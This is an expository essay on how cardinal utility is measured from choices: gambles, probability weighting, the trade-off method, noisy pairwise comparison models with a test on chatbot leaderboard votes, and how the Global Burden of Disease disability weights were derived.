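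Their remaining objection is that players may not treat the probabilities as stated. Suppose a player accepts a one-in-three chance half the time when the prize is 15 cents, although 10 cents would be fair. The player may give 15 cents a utility of only 2, where a straight line would give it 3, or may value money at face value but treat the chance as one in four. Either explanation fits, because the utility and the subjective probability are both unknown and a single equation can't determine them. The psychologist Ward Edwards had found that bettors' subjective probabilities do differ from the stated ones.

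Davidson and colleagues therefore looked for an event that each person treated as an even chance, and had nineteen Stanford students choose mostly between two gambles on it. An even chance weighs both outcomes equally, so the probability cancels when the gambles are compared, as in the test that Suppes and Winet proposed. They set the utility of losing 4 cents at −1 and of gaining 6 cents at +1, then searched for the sums with utilities of −5, −3, 3 and 5. They concluded that cardinal measurement is possible for some people in suitable circumstances.

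### When people do not follow the axioms

Maurice Allais, who had objected to ordinalism, also rejected the independence axiom and devised a pair of choices to show why. In a common version, the first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

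No utilities fit both answers. If the utility of winning nothing is set to 0, the first answer implies that u($1m) is greater than 0.10·u($5m) + 0.89·u($1m), so 0.11·u($1m) is greater than 0.10·u($5m). The second answer implies the opposite. Savage, a leading defender of the theory, gave the same two answers himself, then decided that one was a mistake. Someone who agrees with him on reflection may still have a utility function that their initial answers didn't reflect, but someone who stands by both answers has no utility function of the kind the theorem describes.

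Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, keeps utility but lets people weight probabilities. A gamble that pays x with probability p and a smaller gain y otherwise has the value

w(p)·U(x) + (1 − w(p))·U(y)

where w is an increasing function that may differ from person to person. In the standard gamble, the utility of the sure option is then w(p) rather than p. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, take from earlier studies that people on average weight a chance of one third at about one third, but a chance of two thirds at only about 0.51. An analyst who ignored this would record a utility of 0.67 for an option whose utility is 0.51. More questions would narrow the interval around the wrong number.

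### The trade-off method

One remedy is to arrange the questions so that the weights cancel. Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, do this with two fixed reference outcomes, r and a better one R. The analyst starts from an outcome x₀ and looks for an x₁ that makes the person indifferent between two gambles. One gives x₁ with probability p and r otherwise, and the other gives x₀ with probability p and R otherwise. Under prospect theory, with x₀ better than R,

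w(p)·(U(x₁) − U(x₀)) = (1 − w(p))·(U(R) − U(r))

The gain from x₀ to x₁ makes up for getting r instead of R. Next the analyst replaces x₀ with x₁ and looks for an x₂ that again makes up for the same loss. The right-hand side has not changed, so the step from x₁ to x₂ is worth as much as the step from x₀ to x₁, whatever w(p) is, and the analyst doesn't need to know p.

Wakker and Deneffe tried this on 54 students and medical residents, who imagined choosing between two operations without knowing which of two diseases they had. The questions started from 6 years of life and used 2 and 5 years as the reference outcomes. The 41 people with usable answers gave averages of 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. If 6 years has a utility of 0 and 31.5 years has a utility of 1, the three values in between have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Twenty of the participants also answered standard gambles about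 their own three intermediate values, which gave utilities of 0.535, 0.698 and 0.875. The two methods differed less for sums of money, where standard gambles gave 0.358, 0.563 and 0.793.

Probability weighting accounts for only part of this. If the average weights above apply to these people, 0.698 becomes slightly more than 0.51, close to the expected 0.5. But 0.535 cannot become as low as 0.25, because even a probability of one third has a weight of about one third. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that people who must answer with a probability also pay too much attention to the probabilities and so avoid the risk.

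The trade-off method has its own drawbacks. Each question builds on the previous answer, so errors carry forward. Of the 54 participants, nine gave inconsistent or incomplete answers or could not answer, and four more reached a point where no length of life would make them indifferent. The method also needs outcomes that vary continuously, such as money or years of life, because the analyst has to find x₁ and x₂ and cannot choose them in advance. For a fixed set of options, such as six paintings or four health states, the standard gamble is more practical because it varies the probabilities and leaves the outcomes fixed.

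### Strength of preference or attitude to risk

Suppose an exact measurement gives B a utility of 0.7, with A at 0 and C at 1. B may be 70 percent of the way from A to C in how good it is for the person. Or B may be only halfway, and the person may dislike risk enough to want a 70 percent chance of C before giving up B. Both descriptions imply the same choices among all lotteries.

Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1954 that economists such as Jevons had meant something different by measurable utility, and that there was no reason to expect the numbers derived from choices between gambles to match it. William Baumol argued in a 1958 article, *The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal*, that these numbers are for predicting how a person ranks lotteries and do not measure how intensely the person feels.

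The question matters most when someone adds utilities across people. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if each person and a social planner all satisfy the axioms, and the planner is indifferent whenever everyone else is, then the planner must rank policies by a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Harsanyi saw this as a foundation for utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the theorem does not show these utilities to be amounts of welfare, and John Weymark later worked out the objection in detail. If expected utility u, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranks a person's lotteries correctly, so does u². The person's choices therefore give no reason to treat u rather than u² as their welfare, but adding u across people can rank policies differently from adding u². For example, if one policy gives two people utilities of 0.6 each and another gives them 1 and 0.1,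 the first has the larger sum of utilities, 1.2 against 1.1. If welfare is the square of utility, the second has the larger sum of welfare, 1.01 against 0.72.

Harsanyi answered that, apart from the thrill of gambling, people accept a small chance of winning a prize because they value it much more than the stake. Willingness to take risks would then be evidence of strength of preference. But a person might also be cautious about welfare itself, preferring a middling life for certain to an even chance of a life that is better or worse by the same amount. If so, choices between gambles reflect both strength of preference and this caution.

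Abdellaoui and colleagues compared utility measured from choices between gambles with utility measured by introspection. They first used the trade-off method, which relies on gambles, to find six equal steps in the utility of money for 47 economics students, starting at 5,000 French francs. They then asked the same students, with no risk involved, which sums would make each further step feel as large as the first. After six steps, the average was 26,810 francs from the gambles and 30,161 from introspection. None of the differences between the averages was statistically significant, but the introspective average was higher every time, so a modest gap remains possible.

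Thirty-four of the students also named the guaranteed sum they considered as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of their highest amount and 5,000 francs otherwise. The average was 13,329 francs. Expected utility theory gives this sum a utility of 0.67, while the trade-off averages put it at roughly 0.45. Replacing the two-thirds probability with the weight people usually give it lowers the first figure to 0.51, and after this correction the methods no longer differed significantly. Probability weighting may therefore explain much of the apparent difference between attitude to risk and strength of preference.

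This favours Harsanyi's view, at least for hypothetical sums of money and group averages. But the conclusion depends on introspective answers, because choices among lotteries alone could not have settled the question.

### Learning from decisions nobody set up

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers an observer who can't choose the questions and only watches someone make yes-or-no decisions, such as an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat one who is. If the chance of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of c(1 − q) and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c)q, so the doctor should treat when q is at least c. A doctor who starts treating at a 10 percent chance regards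 a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

Choices with certain outcomes provide no information about this trade-off. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test came back negative, however much they cared about public health. People who weigh health and freedom differently disagree about whether to quarantine a traveller with some symptoms and no test result. When every q is 0 or 1, all values of c between 0 and 1 predict the same decisions, so even unlimited data cannot identify c.

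When cases are uncertain, Laidlaw and Russell prove that estimating c to within ε takes a number of decisions proportional to 1/(p·ε), where p is the density of cases near the threshold. If the cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a precision of 1/128 takes on the order of 128 decisions, whereas an analyst who can choose the questions needs seven. The result requires the observer to know q. Laidlaw and Russell also show that c can still be recovered for some decision-makers who ignore part of the evidence. But if a doctor weights probabilities as in prospect theory, the threshold would reflect both the weighting and the costs, and the observer could not separate them from the threshold alone.

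### When fitted utilities approach the true ones

With finite data, many utility functions fit, and the analyst has to report one. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that the reported functions can approach a wrong one as data accumulate, even if each implies the right ranking. Suppose the true utilities of A, B and C are 0, 0.5 and 1. An analyst might report 1, 1.05 and 1.1, then 1, 1.005 and 1.01 after collecting more data, and so on. Each set ranks every lottery correctly, but the numbers approach 1, 1 and 1, which would mean the person doesn't care which option they get. Fixing the overall size of the numbers does not prevent this.

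Fixing the utilities of two outcomes sets the scale. When the outcomes are sums of money, the analyst knows in advance that the largest is the best and the smallest is the worst, and can set their utilities to 1 and 0. Chambers and colleagues prove that utilities on this scale converge to the true ones whenever the estimated preferences converge to the true preferences, and that suitable sequences of finite experiments make the preferences converge. The result covers expected utility and several alternatives to it.

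Random errors do less harm here than in the list experiment, where a constant 10 percent error rate produced steps that reflected only the error rate. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* shows that, for someone with expected utility preferences who chooses between randomly drawn lotteries, the utilities that contradict the fewest answers converge to the true ones, up to the choice of zero and unit. The person only has to pick the better lottery more than half the time. With A's utility set to 0 and C's to 1, almost every choice between two lotteries tests whether B's utility is above or below some number. The majority answer switches at B's true utility whether the error rate is 10 percent or 30, so the analyst doesn't need to know the link function.

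The guarantee on the number of answers is weak because it must hold for randomly drawn questions and almost any pattern of errors. For three options and a constant error rate, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of answers it requires by 65,536. An analyst who can choose the questions needs far fewer answers. If errors are independent and occur 10 percent of the time, the analyst can ask each of the seven bisection questions nine times and follow the majority. This takes 63 answers and places B in the right interval of width 1/128 more than 99 percent of the time.

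## Repeated noisy comparisons set against numerical scores

Finding the gamble that matches an option takes many questions, and asking people for a number would be simpler. Scores for two options also show which is higher, so they seem to contain everything that comparisons do. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) tested this assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They recruited 100 workers for each of seven tasks and randomly assigned each worker either to score items or to compare them in pairs. In one task, each worker either estimated what fraction of a box a circle filled or said which of two circles was bigger. The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, counting a tie as half an error.

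| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
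| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no right answers, so their figures show how often workers disagreed with each other. In each of the other five tasks, workers who compared items directly made fewer errors.

No calculation can add information to the data it starts from, a result known in information theory as the data processing inequality. So if people compared two circles by scoring each one in their heads and then subtracting, scores would be at least as informative as comparisons. The experiments suggest that people compare them another way. Someone can see which of two circles is larger without estimating either area. Comparisons also avoid calibration problems, such as a worker scoring generously at first and strictly later.

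The time savings are less clear than they look. The comparison version presented the same questions in pairs, according to an earlier draft, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014). If each question appeared in only one pair, workers who compared gave half as many answers, and each answer took 0.9 to 1.5 times as long as a score.

Fewer errors per answer do not guarantee better estimates, because a comparison has only two possible answers and so can carry less information than a score with a hundred. Shah and colleagues therefore took five workers at a time from each group and estimated the underlying quantities, fitting the Thurstone model to the comparisons and a model with normally distributed noise to the scores. They rescaled the estimates to run from −1 to 1, which assumes that the range of the true values is known. The mean squared error for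 spelling mistakes was 0.36 from comparisons and 0.35 from scores, and for piano notes it was 0.44 from comparisons and 0.51 from scores. Neither method did well, since placing every item at 0 would give an error of about 0.4 if the true values were evenly spaced. Comparisons recovered the order better, ranking about 64 percent of pairs correctly for spelling and 76 percent for piano notes, against 56 and 65 percent from scores.

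For distances between cities, comparisons appear to be much more accurate than scores, with an error of 0.17 against 0.33. But the estimates from scores put about 46 percent of pairs in the wrong order, which is hard to reconcile with the 20 percent error rate of individual workers. The 2014 draft has the same estimates but an individual error rate of 46 percent, so the estimates may predate a correction.

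### How wavering supplies a scale

In a random utility model, mistakes become rarer as options get further apart, so win probabilities carry information about distance. Anyone who knows the link function F can work backwards from a win probability p to the difference in utility:

u(x) − u(y) = F⁻¹(p)

For the Bradley–Terry model, F⁻¹(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose someone answers the same questions many times, choosing B over A 70 percent of the time and C over B 90 percent. The table shows what these rates imply under three link functions. The Cauchy curve describes noise that is usually small but occasionally very large.

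| Link function | Step from A to B | Step from B to C | Ratio of steps | B's utility if A is 0 and C is 1 | Predicted chance that C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 0.85 | 2.20 | 2.6 | 0.28 | 95.5% |
| Normal (Thurstone) | 0.52 | 1.28 | 2.4 | 0.29 | 96.5% |
| Cauchy | 0.73 | 3.08 | 4.2 | 0.19 | 91.8% |

Each curve has its own unit, so only the ratios of the steps, not their sizes, can be compared between rows. All three curves reproduce the two observed win probabilities exactly, but they give different values for how much larger the second step is than the first.

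The last column can be used to test the curves. If the analyst already knows the 70 and 90 percent figures exactly and accepts a 5 percent chance of choosing the wrong curve, about 480 comparisons of A and C are enough to tell the logistic curve from the Cauchy. Telling the logistic from the normal takes about 4,200, but the choice between the logistic and the normal makes little difference to B's utility here.

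### If nobody knows the link function

An analyst may assume only that some increasing link function applies to every pair. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, calls this a strong utility representation and credits Debreu (1958) with a simple set of sufficient conditions for it. Under this assumption, a higher win probability means a larger difference in utility, but the probabilities don't determine how much larger. In the example, the step from B to C is larger than the step from A to B, so B's utility is between 0 and one half. Asking directly which step is larger would give the same range.

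As with direct questions, a rich enough set of options can make it possible to recover cardinal utility, even when the link function is unknown. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) defines a stochastic midpoint between x and y as an option m such that x beats m exactly as often as m beats y. The utility of m is halfway between those of x and y whatever the link function is, so an analyst can build a scale by repeated halving, as in Alt's construction. Once the utilities are known, the analyst can also recover the link function by plotting win probabilities against differences in utility.

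Debreu's conditions guarantee that this works. The options must have no gaps: if b beats a more often than some rate q, and c beats a less often, then some option beats a at exactly the rate q. The win probability of x over z must depend continuously on those of x over y and y over z. The remaining requirement is the quadruple condition. If x beats y at least as often as z beats w, then x must beat z at least as often as y beats w. This follows from the model by simple algebra, because

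u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(z) − u(w)

can be rearranged as

u(x) − u(z) ≥ u(y) − u(w)

When all these conditions hold, the choices determine utility except for its zero and unit.

A simpler test of the model, strong stochastic transitivity, needs only three options. If x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time, then x must beat z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. In the example, C must beat A at least 90 percent of the time. All three curves satisfy this condition, so passing the test does not help to choose between them.

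The method fails when people always make the same choice. Davidson and Marschak point out that a person will always prefer six cents to five, and thousands of dollars to nothing. Both win probabilities are 1, so the model would make the two differences in utility equal, which is absurd. They quote an old rule from the psychology of perception, "equally often noticed differences are equal", which has an exception for differences that people notice always or never. Their theory excludes such pairs, and they had no way to extend it to cover them.

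### When some pairs are harder to compare

A common link function also requires every pair to be equally easy to compare, apart from the difference in utility. Suppose someone choosing between a job in London and a job in Edinburgh picks each half the time. The same person always prefers the London job with an extra £100 a year to the London job without it. But adding £100 to the London salary barely changes how often they choose London over Edinburgh. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, and a model with constant noise could fit these choices only if the £100 added both a lot of utility and very little. A better explanation is that two versions of the same job are easier to compare than jobs in different cities.

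The moderate utility model allows for this. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, write it as

P(x over y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y))

where d(x, y) measures how different the two options are in kind. The two London jobs are close together, so even a small difference in utility decides the choice. London and Edinburgh are far apart, so the same difference barely matters. Many standard models of choice are special cases, including the Bradley–Terry model, where d is the same for every pair.

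If d could take any positive value for each pair, win probabilities would reveal only the order of the options. The analyst could pick any utilities in the right order and then set

d(x, y) = (u(x) − u(y)) / F⁻¹(p)

to match every observed win probability. In the example with rates of 70 and 90 percent, utilities of 0, 1 and 2 fit under the logistic curve if d is 1.18 for A and B and 0.46 for B and C. Utilities of 0, 1 and 100 fit equally well if the second figure is 45. No amount of repetition would help.

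In the moderate utility model, d must be a distance, so going from one option to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. This recovers some of the scale. Suppose that C beats A 95.5 percent of the time and the link function is logistic. With A at 0 and C at 1, B's utility must then be between 0.08 and 0.48. That rules out both 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 100, which put B at 0.5 and 0.01 on this scale. With constant noise, the same three rates would put B at a single value, 0.28.

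Choice data can show that the assumption of constant noise is wrong, though the reason may be unclear. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) re-analyses a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent of the time. If the same link function applied to every pair, KitKat would beat fruit snacks at least 84 percent of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts 88 percent. People actually chose KitKat 61 percent of the time. Chocolate may be hard to compare with fruit, but Si shows that differences in taste between people could produce the same figures even if no pair were harder to compare than another.

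Some economists would object that even a perfect fit shows only how consistently people choose, not how strong their preferences are. Baccelli and Mongin examine noisy choice as one of three ways to base cardinal utility on choices, and cautiously defend the possibility. The job example shows why caution is needed. The person chooses with perfect consistency when £100 is at stake but almost at random between two cities, even if moving to the wrong city would be far worse for them than losing £100.

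### A test on chatbot votes

In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) develop a general test of whether comparisons fit a random utility model with a given link function. They fit utilities to half the data, then use the other half to estimate how far the true win probabilities are from the model's predictions. They reject the model if this estimate exceeds a threshold that only 5 percent of datasets exceed when simulated from models that fit perfectly.

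Makur and Singh applied the test to the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, which ranks language models using votes on which of two replies to a prompt is better. They started with the language models that appeared most often in the data and gradually added others, repeating the test on many random splits. For small groups, both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models fit well, and only about 10 percent of splits exceeded the threshold. With 21 language models, about 60 percent did. They suggest that groups of about nine are small enough for an accurate fit.

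This is evidence against a single scale for all 21 models, but part of the misfit may have nothing to do with utility. The test treats "model 1 replied first" and "model 2 replied first" as separate comparisons, so any tendency to favour the first reply counts against the fit. The test also becomes more sensitive as the group grows. With the same number of votes per pair, the smallest average discrepancy it can detect is about half as large for 21 models as for five. Since both link functions fit the small groups, the test does not show which gives the right distances.

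### How many answers it takes to measure a gap

Even with the right link function, some gaps are much harder to measure than others. If someone compares two options n times under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard error of the estimated gap is about

1 / √(n·p·(1 − p))

where p is the win probability. For a gap of 1, the better option wins 73 percent of the time, and 100 answers give a standard error of 0.23. Halving that to about 0.11 takes 400 answers.

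For a gap of 5, the better option wins 99.3 percent of the time. In about half of all samples of 100 answers, it wins every time, and the estimated gap is infinite. In the other samples, the estimate is always too small. It is ln(99), or about 4.6, if the worse option wins once, and lower if it wins more often.

The mathematician L. R. Ford gave the general condition for a finite estimate in 1957. For every way of dividing the options into two groups, at least one option in each group must have beaten an option in the other. If one group has won every comparison with the other, the fitted gap between them grows without limit, as in the sorted list. If no options have been compared across the two groups, the gap can take any value.

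Analysts can avoid infinite estimates by assuming all utilities lie within a known range. Shah and colleagues do this and prove that the worst-case error has no limit if the range can be arbitrarily wide. But when one option has won every comparison, the estimated gap depends on the range the analyst chose.

A better remedy is to compare the two options through intermediate ones. Suppose the analyst has an option halfway across the gap of 5 and collects 50 answers for each half. The better option in each pair wins about 92 percent of the time. The standard error of the whole gap is about 0.76, and the chance of an infinite estimate falls from one half to about 4 percent. Five steps of 1, with 20 answers each, reduce that chance to about 1 percent but raise the standard error to 1.13, because the errors of the steps add up. For a long chain with a fixed total number of answers, steps of about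 2.4 are the most efficient.

Chains of intermediate options help most when the gap is very large. With a gap of 10, the worse option wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, so measuring the gap directly is impractical for most purposes. Splitting it into four steps of 2.5, with 100 answers per step, gives an estimate of the whole gap with a standard error of 0.76.

A chain, however, relies more heavily on the link function. If each of two steps has a win probability of 92.4 percent, the logistic curve predicts that the worst option will beat the best about once in 150 comparisons, while the normal curve predicts about once in 480. An analyst who never compares the best and worst options directly cannot tell which prediction is wrong. The chain also assumes that the noise is the same at every step, and the job example shows that this assumption can fail.

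### How the number of options matters

Shah and colleagues also study how the minimax error, the worst-case error of the best possible method, depends on the number of options. When n answers are spread evenly over d options, the minimax squared error per option grows in proportion to d/n for both comparisons and scores. Doubling the number of options therefore requires only twice as many answers for the same accuracy, even though it roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

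The constants in these bounds are too loose for planning. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and utilities lie between −1 and 1, the 2014 draft's upper bound for comparisons is more than 500 million times its lower bound. The standard error formula gives a more useful figure. If all the options lie within about one unit of each other, roughly 40 answers per option, spread over many different pairs, give each utility a standard error of about 0.25 relative to the average. For 1,000 options that is 40,000 answers, while sorting them takes about 8,500 if every answer is correct.

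The choice between comparisons and scores depends on how noisy each is. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison and σ_c that of the noise in a single score. If people compared options by subtracting two independent scores, σ would be √2·σ_c, or about 1.41·σ_c. In the final version of their paper, published in 2016, Shah and the same colleagues conclude from the error rates in the experiments that σ is typically smaller than this. But for a large number of nearly tied options, σ must be smaller still, below about 1.13·σ_c, for comparisons to give more accurate utilities per answer, because each comparison reveals only which option came out ahead.

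We can estimate σ roughly from the table of error rates by assuming that all pairs in a task were equally far apart. This gives a σ of about 0.87·σ_c for circles and about 0.93·σ_c for piano notes, both of which favour comparisons. For spelling mistakes, σ is about 1.13·σ_c, which favours neither method, and the two methods did estimate spelling mistakes about equally well. An analyst can run the same check on a small sample with known answers before deciding how to collect the rest of the data.

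### Which pairs to compare

The choice of pairs can matter as much as the number of answers. Suppose an analyst can collect 1,900 answers about 20 nearly tied options. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparing all 190 pairs ten times each gives a standard error of 0.20 for the difference between any two options. Comparing one central option with each of the other 19, 100 times each, gives a standard error of 0.28 for the difference between any two of those 19. Arranging the options in a line and comparing each neighbouring pair 100 times gives a standard error of 0.87 for the difference between the two ends, because the error builds up over 19 steps.

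Shah and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. Comparing all pairs, or comparing every option with one central option, gives a total squared error that scales as d²/n, the best possible rate. If options are compared only with their neighbours in a line or ring, the worst-case error grows at least as fast as d³/n. The same is true of two groups that are compared thoroughly within each group but connected by only one pair, because that pair provides the only information about how the groups compare.

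An analyst can get the best rate by comparing each option with only a few others, provided the pairs form an expander, a network with no bottleneck between any two large groups. Pairs picked at random usually form one. With 1,000 options and ten partners each, this takes 5,000 different pairs out of a possible 499,500.

Shah and colleagues tested these results on real judgements by recruiting 140 workers for each of three tasks, on circles, ages and distances, and assigning them at random to five patterns of comparison. Errors were smallest for the pattern that compared all pairs and largest for the line.

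They also conjectured an exact rule for how the error depends on which pairs are compared. If each comparison were a wire joining two options, the total error would be proportional to the average resistance between options. This explains why a line does badly, since current has only one path from one end to the other. Lee and Courtade later proved stronger lower bounds on the error in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, confirming one direction of the conjecture.

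The poor results for a line are consistent with the advice to measure large gaps through intermediate options, because they apply to options that are nearly tied. With 20 such options, comparing the two ends directly is very informative, and a line leaves that comparison out. When the ends are 10 units apart, a direct comparison almost always has the same answer, so the steps in between provide nearly all the information. For options that span a wide range, the analyst should therefore choose many overlapping pairs that are close enough for the worse option to win sometimes. Choosing these pairs requires a rough ranking, which a small initial round of random comparisons can provide.

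## Disability weights from questions about who is healthier

Noisy comparisons can show how far apart options are, but they don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Health planners need both, because to choose between preventing deaths and preventing blindness, they have to know how bad blindness is compared with death. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury, therefore gives every health state a disability weight. A weight of 0 means full health, and 1 means a loss equivalent to death. Preventing ten years of blindness counts as much as saving six years of life if blindness has a weight of 0.6, but only two years if the weight is 0.2.

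A panel of ten health experts set the project's 1996 weights by judging 483 health states, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. According to the forum post *Disability Weights*, the panel first agreed on weights for 22 conditions, using questions about how many people with one condition it would be worth curing instead of people with another. It then placed the remaining conditions by comparing them with those 22. Critics objected to the questions and the panel's small size. For the 2010 round, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) asked the public a simpler question in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*.

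### The surveys

Respondents read short descriptions of two hypothetical people, each with a different health state, and said which person was healthier. The descriptions covered symptoms and everyday functioning in plain words and mostly left out the cause. Interviewers surveyed 13,902 adults in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and asked each to make 15 comparisons. Another 16,328 people from 167 countries took part online, and 93 percent of them had higher education. The interviews used 108 health states that could plausibly last a lifetime and needed no more than 35 words to describe. The web survey added 112 more, for a total of 220.

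A computer picked the pairs at random. The 379,492 answers average about 16 for each of the 24,090 possible pairs, or about 3,450 for each state. Few people saw the same pair twice, so the noise in these data includes disagreement between people as well as inconsistency in each person's own answers.

### From answers to weights

Salomon and colleagues first ran a probit regression on all the answers together, which fits the Thurstone model with constant noise. The regression gives each of the 220 health states a severity, s, which is higher for less healthy states. The zero of this scale is arbitrary, and its unit is the spread of the noise.

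A commenter on *Disability Weights* pointed out a problem with including full health and death among the options and reading the weights off directly. Almost everyone would judge a person in full health to be healthier than a person with any condition, so the fitted gap between them could be infinite even for a trivial condition. The scale therefore needed an anchor from another kind of question.

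One version of the web survey asked respondents to compare health programmes, using 30 of the states. About 4,000 people answered these questions, according to the forum post. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015) repeated the exercise in Europe, and *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* gives their wording. One programme prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that causes rapid death, and the other prevented a larger number, N, from getting an illness that is not fatal but causes lifelong health problems. Respondents chose the programme they thought had the greater overall benefit to population health. Someone who finds the programmes equally good implicitly gives the non-fatal illness a weight of 1,000/N. Each answer shows only whether the respondent's weight is above or below 1,000/N, so Salomon and colleagues used another regression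 to estimate a weight for each state.

They then fitted a straight line linking these weights to the severities from the comparisons:

s = α + β·ln(w / (1 − w))

Solving this equation for w gives a weight for each of the 220 states, including those that never appeared in a programme question. The logarithm is the log-odds, or logit, of w. It can take any value from minus to plus infinity, so every severity receives a weight between 0 and 1. Salomon and colleagues chose it because it suited earlier data on disability weights. Finally, they simulated the variation between surveys on the log-odds scale, converted the simulated values to weights and averaged them.

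### The weight for blindness

The published weight for blindness is 0.195, and an example with invented percentages shows how answers could lead to it. Suppose the programme questions give a weight of 0.1 to mild chronic neck pain and 0.5 to the untreated loss of both legs, which means people are indifferent at 10,000 cases of neck pain and at 2,000 cases of leg loss. In the comparisons, 61 percent judge the person with neck pain healthier than the blind person, and 70 percent judge the blind person healthier than the person without legs.

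Under the normal curve, these rates put blindness 0.28 units above neck pain and 0.52 units below the loss of both legs, or 35 percent of the way from one to the other. The log-odds of 0.1 and 0.5 are −2.20 and 0. The point 35 percent of the way from the first to the second is −1.43, which converts to a weight of 0.193. Averaging over moderate variation between surveys adds 0.002 or 0.003.

Suppose 80 percent judge an infertile person healthier than the person with neck pain. The same calculation gives infertility a weight of 0.011, which is also the published figure. The table shows what happens to both weights if one part of the calculation changes and the comparison answers stay the same.

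| Calculation | Blindness | Infertility |
|---|---|---|
| Normal noise, log-odds rescaling | 0.193 | 0.011 |
| Logistic noise | 0.192 | 0.010 |
| Cauchy noise | 0.187 | 0.007 |
| Loss of both legs anchored at 0.333 | 0.158 | 0.022 |
| Logarithm of the weight instead of its log-odds | 0.175 | 0.019 |
| Straight line from severity to weight | 0.239 | −0.319 |

The comparisons give the order of the conditions and the win rates, and the noise curve converts those rates into relative distances. The choice of curve barely affects the weight for blindness, which lies between the two anchors. Infertility lies outside the anchors, and its weight varies threefold across the curves, even excluding the straight line, which would make infertility better than full health.

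The log-odds rescaling also changes the relative sizes of the gaps, because it is not a positive affine transformation. In this example, suppose 69 percent of people judge one person healthier than another. If the healthier person's condition has a weight of 0.01, the other condition's weight is about 0.03 higher, but if the first weight is 0.5, the second is about 0.30 higher. The percentage is the same in both cases, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from the rescaling.

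This matters most for mild conditions. The European survey asked about programmes that prevented between 1,500 and 10,000 non-fatal cases, so its questions directly tested only weights between 0.1 and 0.67. If the 2010 survey used the same numbers, 101 of its 220 published weights are below the tested range. These weights depend heavily on the assumption that the line fitted to more severe conditions also holds for milder ones.

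### Easy comparisons

The regression takes near-unanimous answers to mean a large gap in health. As a counterexample, a commenter on the forum post compared moderate back pain with the same back pain plus an amputated toe. Nearly everyone would call the person with all their toes healthier, but only because the comparison is easy. Like the job offers that differ by £100, this pair breaks the assumption of constant noise.

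The error could be very large. Chronic back pain without leg pain has a published weight of 0.366, and losing a toe has a published weight of 0.008. If 95 percent of people preferred the back pain alone to the same pain with a missing toe, and the regression used only this pair, the scale in the example above would give the combination a weight of 0.98.

Another commenter raised the problem with one of the method's designers. The designer agreed that it could cause trouble in principle, but replied that each weight rests on many comparisons, some easy and some hard, so the errors should average out. Random pairing supports this reply, because few of the other 219 states repeat a given description with one symptom added. The reply would be less convincing for a survey made up mainly of such pairs.

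### Health or welfare

Some of the new weights were far below the old ones. Blindness fell from 0.60 to 0.195 and infertility from 0.18 to about 0.01. Profound intellectual disability received 0.157, less than half the weight of chronic back pain. Four of the study's co-authors, including the ophthalmologist Hugh Taylor, helped write a 2013 letter about the vision weights.

One explanation is that the question had changed. The 1996 weights were supposed to reflect the value society places on averting each disease, as *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* explains, while the 2010 survey asked only who was healthier. People may think infertility makes a life much worse without considering an infertile person unhealthy. A commenter on the forum post, who had been involved late in the project, argued that priorities should depend on how bad conditions are for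 people's lives and recommended using other weights. Nord (2013), in *Disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease 2010*, objected that "health" as a single quantity has no clear meaning and probably biases the assessments.

Salomon and colleagues deliberately chose to measure health rather than welfare. They noted that treaties and constitutions give health a special status, and argued that judgments of health should vary less between societies than judgments of welfare. For example, the same injury may reduce someone's welfare more in a country without disability insurance. They accepted that the focus on health might partly explain the low weight for blindness, and suggested that the public may see intellectual disability as less of a health problem than professionals do.

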